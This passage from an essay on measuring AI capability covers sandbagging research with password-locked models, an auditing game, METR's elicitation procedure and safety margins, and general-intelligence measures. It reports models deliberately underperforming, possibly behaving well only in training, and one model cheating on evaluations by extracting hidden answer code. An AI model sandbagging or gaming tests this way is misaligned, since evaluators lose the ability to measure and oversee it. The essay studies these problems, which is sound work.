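The training also has to penalise underperformance, so somebody must be able to tell a poor answer from the model's best. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) examines a case where this is difficult. A model searches code for security flaws and leaves out the ones that are hard to find. A human reviewer or a weaker model checks its report, but neither has a complete list of the flaws.

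### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password proves that the ability is there. Researchers can then try to elicit it without the password and calculate how much of it they recover:

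recovery = (S_elicited − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. When answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from a subject outside the locked set were much less effective.

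The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, scores stayed below the password level however many examples Greenblatt and colleagues used. Testers would face the same problem with a model that could do a task better than anyone available to demonstrate it.

If testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning instead. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it seldom produced a correct solution to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning could fail to elicit abilities from models built to resist it, although fine-tuning on examples quickly restored those abilities.

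In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a network's internal activity while it runs. They tested these methods on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, whose stronger lock redirects this internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked, and the researchers recommended it as the method of choice.

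Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, then showed that a different kind of steering works on multiple-choice questions after all. They recorded a model's internal activity in its locked and unlocked states and took the average difference between the two as a direction, v. Ordinary steering pushes the activity some distance along such a direction. Their method sets its position on v to the value it has in the unlocked state, t*:

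h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h is the internal activity at one layer, and h·v is its position along v. In one small model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Moving it only to 0 therefore left accuracy low, which may explain why weaker steering had failed.

The method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden ability across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, about as much as fine-tuning. On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on a circuit-broken model because the network redirected its activity after each edit. On code generation, it worked for models specialised in programming but was unreliable for a general-purpose model.

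However, unlike fine-tuning, the method requires observing each model while it shows its ability. To find t* for the password-locked models, Le and colleagues supplied the password. Someone testing an unfamiliar model doesn't have the password and may not know whether there is one. The direction also depended on how the models were locked. A direction taken from models told in a prompt to answer wrongly did not unlock models locked by fine-tuning.

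*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that switching off certain attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between tokens, restored some of the ability suppressed during sandbagging. These were the heads whose connections changed most during sandbagging, and switching them off hardly affected performance in the honest condition.

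Le and colleagues describe editing a model's weights or internal activity as a way to estimate an upper bound on what it can do, whereas prompting gives a lower bound. But the best score from an edited model is also only the best anyone has found. Editing may bring testers closer to the limit, but they still need premises like those above to claim they have reached it.

### Testers who did not know which models were locked

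The researchers in these experiments knew that each model had a hidden ability. AISI ran a game in which the testers did not know which models had one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a trigger was present, and a blue team had to identify those two. Both came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, and Oak only on hacking exercises.

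The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly clearing Cedar and suspecting all three harmless models. With fine-tuning and another 80 person-hours, it classified two correctly. Some of the results in the table come from follow-up work after the game.

| Method | Sandbagging models | Harmless models |
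|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts | Small gains, less for Cedar than for some harmless models | Often similar gains |
| Fine-tuning on one correct example from the same test | Full recovery for both | Gains of 10 points in two cases, and far more at tic-tac-toe |
| Fine-tuning on one example from a different test | Large gains for Cedar, almost none for Oak | Some gains |
| Training the model not to refuse harmful requests | No gain, and lower scores on most tests | No gain |

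Fine-tuning on the same test restored performance well, but it was less good at showing which models had been sandbagging, because harmless models sometimes improved too. It can also recover more than was hidden. On the hacking exercises, Oak gained about 35 points from a single example but only 13 from its password. The other roughly 22 points must have come from something the example taught or from an ability the password didn't reveal. At tic-tac-toe, the opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the game in its training example.

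The blue team also mistook a lack of ability for concealment, the opposite of the mistake evaluators usually worry about. One harmless model, Yew, was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was. The team expected more of a model that size and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. The rules rewarded confident answers, so that figure may overstate how sure the team was.

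An evaluator who wants only an upper bound can avoid this difficulty, because it doesn't matter why a model improves. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune models on the task being evaluated to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to detect it. Their evidence comes from one blue team and ten models, including five simpler ones from a trial game, which is too little to estimate any method's success rate reliably.

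### How natural hidden abilities may differ

A password lock is a simple rule, but a model's natural reasons for underperforming may depend on its situation in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues point out two further differences. Their locked models still made weak attempts at each task, which reinforcement learning could improve. They had also trained the models to do the tasks well before locking them, so the hidden ability may have been unusually easy to recover.

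They tested part of this worry on small networks that applied a series of simple functions to a list of numbers. Networks locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks that learned the task first and were locked later, but the total was still small. This suggests that fine-tuning can also remove locks that weren't added late in training, although a toy task is weak evidence about large models.

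Deliberate sandbagging could be easier or harder to deal with than a password lock. A model that has to work out when to underperform may do so in its written reasoning, where testers can read it, whereas the locked models in AISI's game had no need to reason about it. But a model that sandbags deliberately might also perform well whenever it appeared to be in training and go back to underperforming elsewhere. Fine-tuning would then seem to work without solving the problem.

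Many hidden abilities involve no sandbagging. In 2022, models improved when users asked them to reason step by step, and nobody had hidden that ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite another natural case, in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. Password-locked models resemble these cases in that the right prompt reveals the ability, but they can't represent abilities that depend on tools or a better scaffold. An elicitation method could unlock every password-locked model and still miss the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 that Astra got from better memory.

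Locked models are therefore most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, its failure to find an ability in a new model is little evidence that the ability is absent. Success on locked models doesn't show that a method will work on other models, because locked models may be an easy test.

### Which failures testers may correct

METR's guidelines for evaluators turn these ideas into a procedure. Testers first use a set of development tasks to improve the scaffold, the prompts and, where possible, the model's training. They stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. Then they run the final test and sort the remaining failures into three categories.

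| Type of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Correct it and run the task again, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or leave it if a fix made on the development tasks didn't carry over |

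METR sets conditions for calling a model's habit spurious, so that testers don't excuse every failure. An attentive person without special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and the mistake should recur in the same direction. A little training could probably correct a model that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks, but a model that errs in both directions may be unable to judge difficulty.

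Scores can differ a lot depending on how testers treat spurious failures, such as refusals. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 successes, 20 refusals and 40 real failures. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures, 50% if testers leave them out and 60% if they count as successes. If testers rerun the 20 refused tasks and get no more refusals, the score will be between 40% and 60%. Counting refusals as successes is therefore the cautious choice for an upper bound.

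METR suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model. The evaluators finish by stating that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Another team can test the first claim by trying to get a better score.

### Rules and safety margins

In the European Union, the main rules on elicitation are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company that follows the code complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the underlying law from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement on the same site, the people who led the drafting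 say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the part on severe risks.

That part of the code applies to models and not to AI systems, but it commits companies to assess a model by what it could do in various systems. They must consider, as far as they can foresee, the architecture of the system around the model, the other software it may become part of and the computing resources available when it runs.

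According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the appendix on testing, companies must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. They can do this by adjusting computation, rate limits, scaffolds, tools and prompts, or by fine-tuning. Some tests are exempt from the appendix. During development, companies also run lighter checks, such as automated tests, to decide when to run a fuller assessment. A low score on one of these checks is therefore weak evidence for an upper bound on what the model can do.

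Developers' policies rely on upper bounds too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how developers define capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to automate AI research, and commit to testing whether their models are close to those thresholds. When a model gets close, the policies call for stronger protection of its weights and stricter limits on its use.

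Because a test may understate what a model can do, a developer needs to act before the measured score reaches the threshold. If m is the measured score, T the threshold and Δ the safety margin, it should act when

m + Δ ≥ T

The margin has to cover random error in the score, any improvement from better elicitation and any change in the model before the next test. With a threshold of 60% and a margin of 15 points, the developer would act when the model scored 45%.

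The hard part is justifying the 15-point margin. Earlier tests are one source of evidence, and METR's proposal for follow-up by other teams would help build that record. Suppose other teams raised the score by between 2 and 14 points after ten earlier evaluations. If the next model is like those ten, it has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of a larger gain than any of them. A developer who finds that risk too high needs a larger margin or a longer record.

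The calculation fails if the next improvement is of a new kind. A margin based on years of small prompt improvements would not have covered the jump in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score when its scaffold changed.

### A ceiling that depends on what counts as success

Testers also have to decide which successes to count. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

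METR calculated Sol's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

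Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate of GPT-5.6's time horizon is close to Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The estimates differ so much because success rates usually fall slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose that, in ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success. Suppose also that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, and that the choice of rule shifts the log-odds equally at every length. The time horizon is then about 25 times longer under the most lenient rule than under the strictest. These numbers are invented,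 but the ratio is close to METR's.

Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating produces the widest interval because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which show where Sol's success rate falls below half.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, an attempt to read the answer is not an attempt to write the software, so it is no more evidence about programming ability than a refusal is. This is a reason to leave such attempts out. But if Sol cheated mostly on tasks that it couldn't have done honestly, the remaining attempts would make it look better than it is. METR's usual rule could make Sol look worse than it is, because it counts Sol as failing tasks that it might have completed if it had tried, so the rule is a poor basis for an upper bound. METR's guidelines, by contrast, allow testers to count a refusal as a success.

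Rerunning the tasks with the loopholes closed would be a better test. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help. But someone who wants to know whether Sol can find and exploit weaknesses in software has good reason to count extracting hidden code as a success, even though it is cheating.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The upper bound on Sol thus depends largely on the assumption that Sol continues the trend of earlier models, which METR could not check with the time-horizon test. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports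 that it changed no conclusions as a result.

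## Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

METR relied on Sol's scores on other benchmarks to judge it, which makes sense only if much the same ability affects performance on many different tasks. Such a general ability is the third meaning of raw intelligence. Some researchers define it and work out what a perfect test would measure, while others look for what the real scores in a table have in common.

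### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed earlier definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, so it may be a person, a program or a model in a scaffold. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

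- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action from the full history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward from the same history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment.
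- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen universal Turing machine, the reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Because the set of environments E is infinite, they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count more. A chess computer such as Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns little reward in any environment except chess.

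Two small environments from their paper show how the sum works. In the first, the agent picks "up" or "down" on each turn and earns a reward whenever it changes its choice. In the second, it stands at the bottom of a playground slide. It can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then, on the next turn, earn 16 times what resting would earn on that turn. In both, the rewards halve every turn.

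Suppose agent A remembers its last action but considers only the next reward, while agent B plans ahead but can't remember its last action. The program lengths below are invented. If we ignore the time the agents need to learn the rules and set the best possible total in each environment to 1, their values are as follows.

| Environment | Value for A | Value for B | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 |
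|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1 | 0.5 | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Slide | 0.19 | 1 | 4 bits | 2 bits |

On machine 1, the weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.19. Machine 2 swaps the weights, so A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.28. Which agent counts as more intelligent therefore depends on the reference machine, although neither agent's behavior changes.

### What the reference machine can do to a ranking

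Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a translator, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a translator. Legg and Hutter found this somewhat reassuring. They acknowledged that the order of agents could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. However, the limit still allows large changes in an environment's weight, because K is an exponent. A difference of 10 bits in K multiplies or divides the weight by 1,024.

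Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can completely overturn a ranking.

1. Take any agent and find its first action.
2. Describe an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight.
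4. The agent now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

The construction can give a low score even to AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when measured with its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives a score as close to the maximum as one likes.

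Leike and Hutter agree that their contrived machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that we could use to exclude them. One proposal is to require short translators between the chosen machine and an ordinary one. In a related construction by Leike and Hutter, a translator of about 10 bits is enough in one direction, and the length in the other direction depends on how complicated the favoured agent is. We would also need to have already chosen a standard to call the second machine ordinary.

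Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents act differently, some computable environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. Which of them scores higher therefore depends on how the environments are weighted.

The formula therefore can't show that one model is more intelligent than another independently of any choice about what counts, because nothing inside either model determines the weights. Not every comparison is arbitrary, though. If we compare models only on tasks people care about, one may well do better on all of them, but the list of tasks is then part of the claim.

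Universal intelligence is also a poor measure of a model without its scaffold. The agent in the formula responds to its whole history, but a network responds only to what software puts in its context window. GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's two scaffolds would be two agents with two values of Υ.

Others object to the weights themselves. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity that justifies the weights. Because no program can compute K exactly, Legg and Veness had to look for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

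### Chollet's measure of learning

Universal intelligence depends on what an agent achieves, however it came to be able to achieve it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that a developer can obtain almost any level of skill at a known task by programming the solution or supplying enough training data. ARC Prize calls this buying skill. Chollet defines intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skill, given what the system knew at the start and what it experienced. In simplified form, his formula is

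intelligence = average over tasks of [w × D / (P + E)]

Here w is the value we place on reaching a certain level of skill at the task. D is the difficulty of generalising, the share of a good solution that the training examples don't reveal. P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. E is experience, the relevant information that the system receives while it learns. Chollet measures D, P and E by the lengths of programs. P is roughly the information a model contains about a task, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure, divided by the length of the full solution.

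Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with w = 1 and D = 0.5, so they would tie on a leaderboard that ranks systems by skill. The first began with 70% of the solution and needed experience worth 10%, so it scores 0.5/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 0.6. The second began with 10% and needed experience worth 20%, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 1.7.

A scaffold written for one game is like the first system. Its programmer has played the game, worked out the rules and put them into the code. The programmer did most of the generalising, so the scaffold's success is mostly evidence of the programmer's intelligence. Chollet therefore wants tests that neither the system nor its developer has seen.

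General-purpose memory is a harder case, because engineers write that code too. The code for retained reasoning, for example, contains no information about any game, so it hardly changes P. But retaining reasoning reduces E, because the system doesn't have to learn the same things twice. If P is 0.1 and D is 0.5, and E falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score rises from 0.5 to 1.25.

So a general memory feature makes the system more intelligent by this definition, but a built-in solution would not. Chollet treats general ways of learning as part of what a test should measure, and memory is plausibly one of them. A memory feature would be an exception if its developer had tuned it on the test, for example by choosing which details of the games a summary should keep, because that would build some knowledge of the games into the feature.

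Chollet distinguishes general resources from task-specific ones, which is different from distinguishing the model from its scaffold. Excluding all scaffolds would penalise the use of general-purpose memory, but would still count any skill that a developer had produced by training the weights on similar games.

The formula is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can calculate how much of a solution was already in its training data. Someone also has to choose the tasks, a value for each and a fixed universal machine, so the results still depend on choices made outside the system. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Universal Intelligence* leaves out computational efficiency, arguing that a rat with human problem-solving ability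 wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Both definitions still favor agents that learn quickly, since under *Universal Intelligence* a slow learner loses reward in the meantime and gets a lower Υ.

### Extracting a general factor from a table

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, g, explained the pattern. Researchers can do the same kind of analysis on AI models, using a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

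1. Rescale each column so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted total of the columns vary most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This total is the first principal component, and the weights are its loadings.
4. Divide the variance of the total by the number of columns, which gives the share of variance that the component explains.

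A model's general score is a weighted total of its test scores. If all K tests correlate equally at r, the general score accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variation in test scores across models. That share is 84% for five tests that correlate at 0.8, and would be 20% even if the five tests were unrelated. Many researchers use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variation specific to each test.

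Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied these steps to 19 language models with scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in human testing. It weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, with loadings between 0.44 and 0.46, so the general factor is practically the plain average of the rescaled scores.

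Larger studies also find a strong common factor. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises their result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity in six domains.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
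|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

The creativity result might only reflect general capability. To check, the researchers removed the part of each creativity score that they could predict from a test of letter-string analogies, and one factor remained. But a single narrow test measures general capability imperfectly, so removing its influence would leave much of that capability in the scores.

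### One factor or several

Other studies report more than one factor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2023 analysis of 29 models found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the factors were not independent. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors and concluded that model size had little effect on most of them.

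The number of factors depends partly on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used varimax rotation, which looks for uncorrelated factors that each load heavily on a few tests. This tends to spread a general factor over several specific ones. Rotated and unrotated factors reproduce the same correlations equally well, so the data alone can't determine whether there is one large ability with some smaller ones or several abilities of similar size. Psychologists had the same argument about people in the 1930s, when Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities.

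Krakauer looked for further structure by subtracting the first component and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation beneath the general factor, but the subtraction by itself produces most of that average. When the loadings are equal, a model's five remainders must add up to zero, and if they also vary by similar amounts, their average correlation is −0.25.

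The remaining correlations are more informative and show a second dimension, which separates kinds of task. Competition mathematics correlated positively with advanced science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), but school mathematics had a strong negative correlation with advanced science (−0.80).

Greg Burnham applied the same technique to a wider set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 article for Epoch AI. The second component distinguished models that were relatively good at agent tasks but relatively weak at mathematics and vision, most notably Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic may have trained its models with different priorities, or the agent tests may have used scaffolds that suited them. One score per model on each benchmark isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

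Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from only four models, far too few to establish a change. When Krakauer added models to the analysis one at a time and kept the earlier ones in, the general factor always explained more than 90% of the variance.

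The first component's share of the variance can also fall without any new specialisation. Suppose every score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to the test, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the general part has a standard deviation of 20 points, the tests correlate at 0.94 and the first component of five tests explains 95% of the variance. If the models are so similar that the general part also has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the tests correlate at 0.5 and the first component explains 60%.

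### How Epoch builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index also assumes one main ability, but it estimates it differently, because most models have no score on most benchmarks. A newer model may have taken only difficult tests and an older one only easy tests. The method, which Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), fits this curve to all the available scores:

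score of model m on benchmark b = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, a_b is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability, and σ converts log-odds into a proportion, as in the formula of Ge and colleagues. A computer adjusts the values of C_m, D_b and a_b until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Models tested on both easy and difficult benchmarks make it possible to place the two groups of benchmarks on the same scale.

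Only differences in C affect the predictions, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 where ten points equalled one unit of log-odds, a model at 150 would score 50% and a model at 160 would score 73%.

Unlike Ge and colleagues' formula, this one has no term for the scaffold. If one developer's models always ran in a scaffold that raised their log-odds by one unit, the index would count that whole unit as part of the models' ability.

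### What a common factor leaves open

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern in the scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause the pattern. Evidence of the pattern isn't enough to establish the capacity, since Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern can arise without any general capacity.

To illustrate his idea, suppose a mind has 1,000 small skills that vary independently from person to person, and every test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component explains about 55% of the variance, a typical figure for human tests, even though each skill is used, on average, in only five of them.

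There are further reasons to expect a common factor in AI models' scores. Each developer tries to make its next model better at everything, and models learn from overlapping text. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and train with them in mind. When Krakauer removed the steady rise of scores with release date, the first component's share on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. Much of the factor remained, but release date only roughly captures the advantages of newer or better-funded models.

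*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests another explanation, that current benchmarks overlap so much that they keep measuring the same thing. If so, testing the same models on more varied benchmarks would produce a weaker first factor.

A factor therefore describes differences within a population of models, and we couldn't find it by examining only one of them. If only one model existed, there would be no correlations and no factor, even though the model's abilities would be the same. Chollet compares the general factor to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, and fitness usefully summarizes this, but that doesn't mean the body has a separate part that produces fitness.

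The scores in the table also depend on the scaffolds the models used. If well-funded developers produce both the best models and the best scaffolds, the scaffolds will raise the same models' scores on many tests. This strengthens the common factor without changing the models' weights. Only a table with scores for each model in several scaffolds could show how much of the factor comes from the scaffolds.

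Whether one general ability lies behind the scores may not matter for prediction. A general score can help predict how a model will do on a new benchmark, as long as the benchmark resembles the old ones and testers run it in a similar way. The prediction becomes unreliable if a company puts the model into a very different scaffold.

### Standard conditions in tests of people

Psychologists face the same problem, and they handle it by standardizing the test conditions rather than removing them. An IQ test has fixed instructions, time limits and materials, and the score compares a person with others who took the test in the same way. Examiners let a short-sighted person wear glasses, because the test isn't meant to measure eyesight, but they don't let anyone use an answer key. Whether they allow a calculator depends on which ability the test is meant to measure.

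The conditions include how hard people try. In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli distinguished workers' typical performance, which is what they do day to day, from their maximum performance. Workers give their maximum when they know someone is assessing them, accept an instruction to do their best and need to keep it up only briefly. The researchers measured supermarket cashiers' maximum speed by timing them on set loads of groceries, and their typical speed from checkout computer records. The two speeds correlated at only about 0.14 among new cashiers and 0.32 among experienced ones.

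The fastest cashiers under test were therefore often not the fastest at work. The figures are low partly because either kind of performance is hard to measure with a short test in one job. A 2012 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and Daniel Whitman found an average correlation of 0.42 after correcting for measurement error, so the two kinds of performance are still far from interchangeable. The gap between a model's best-elicited score and its score in a product is similar, although it may come from a smaller token budget rather than the boredom that can slow a cashier.

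Incentives can change IQ scores too. In 2011, Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined the results of experiments that offered randomly chosen people rewards for doing well. Rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations on average, or nearly 10 IQ points. The gain was about 0.94 standard deviations for people with below-average scores and 0.26 for the rest. If these figures were right, subtracting a fixed amount for motivation wouldn't correct the scores. Subtracting a fixed amount for the scaffold has the same problem when some models gain more from it than others.

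The size of the effect is in serious doubt, however. Some of the largest gains came from experiments by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist whom a US court convicted in 1988 over false reports of other research. In 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac reported three randomised experiments with 1,201 adults. Payment raised scores by about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points, and the effect wasn't statistically significant in any of the three. Healthy adult volunteers may already try fairly hard without payment, so it could still have larger effects in children or in people who see no reason to take the test seriously.
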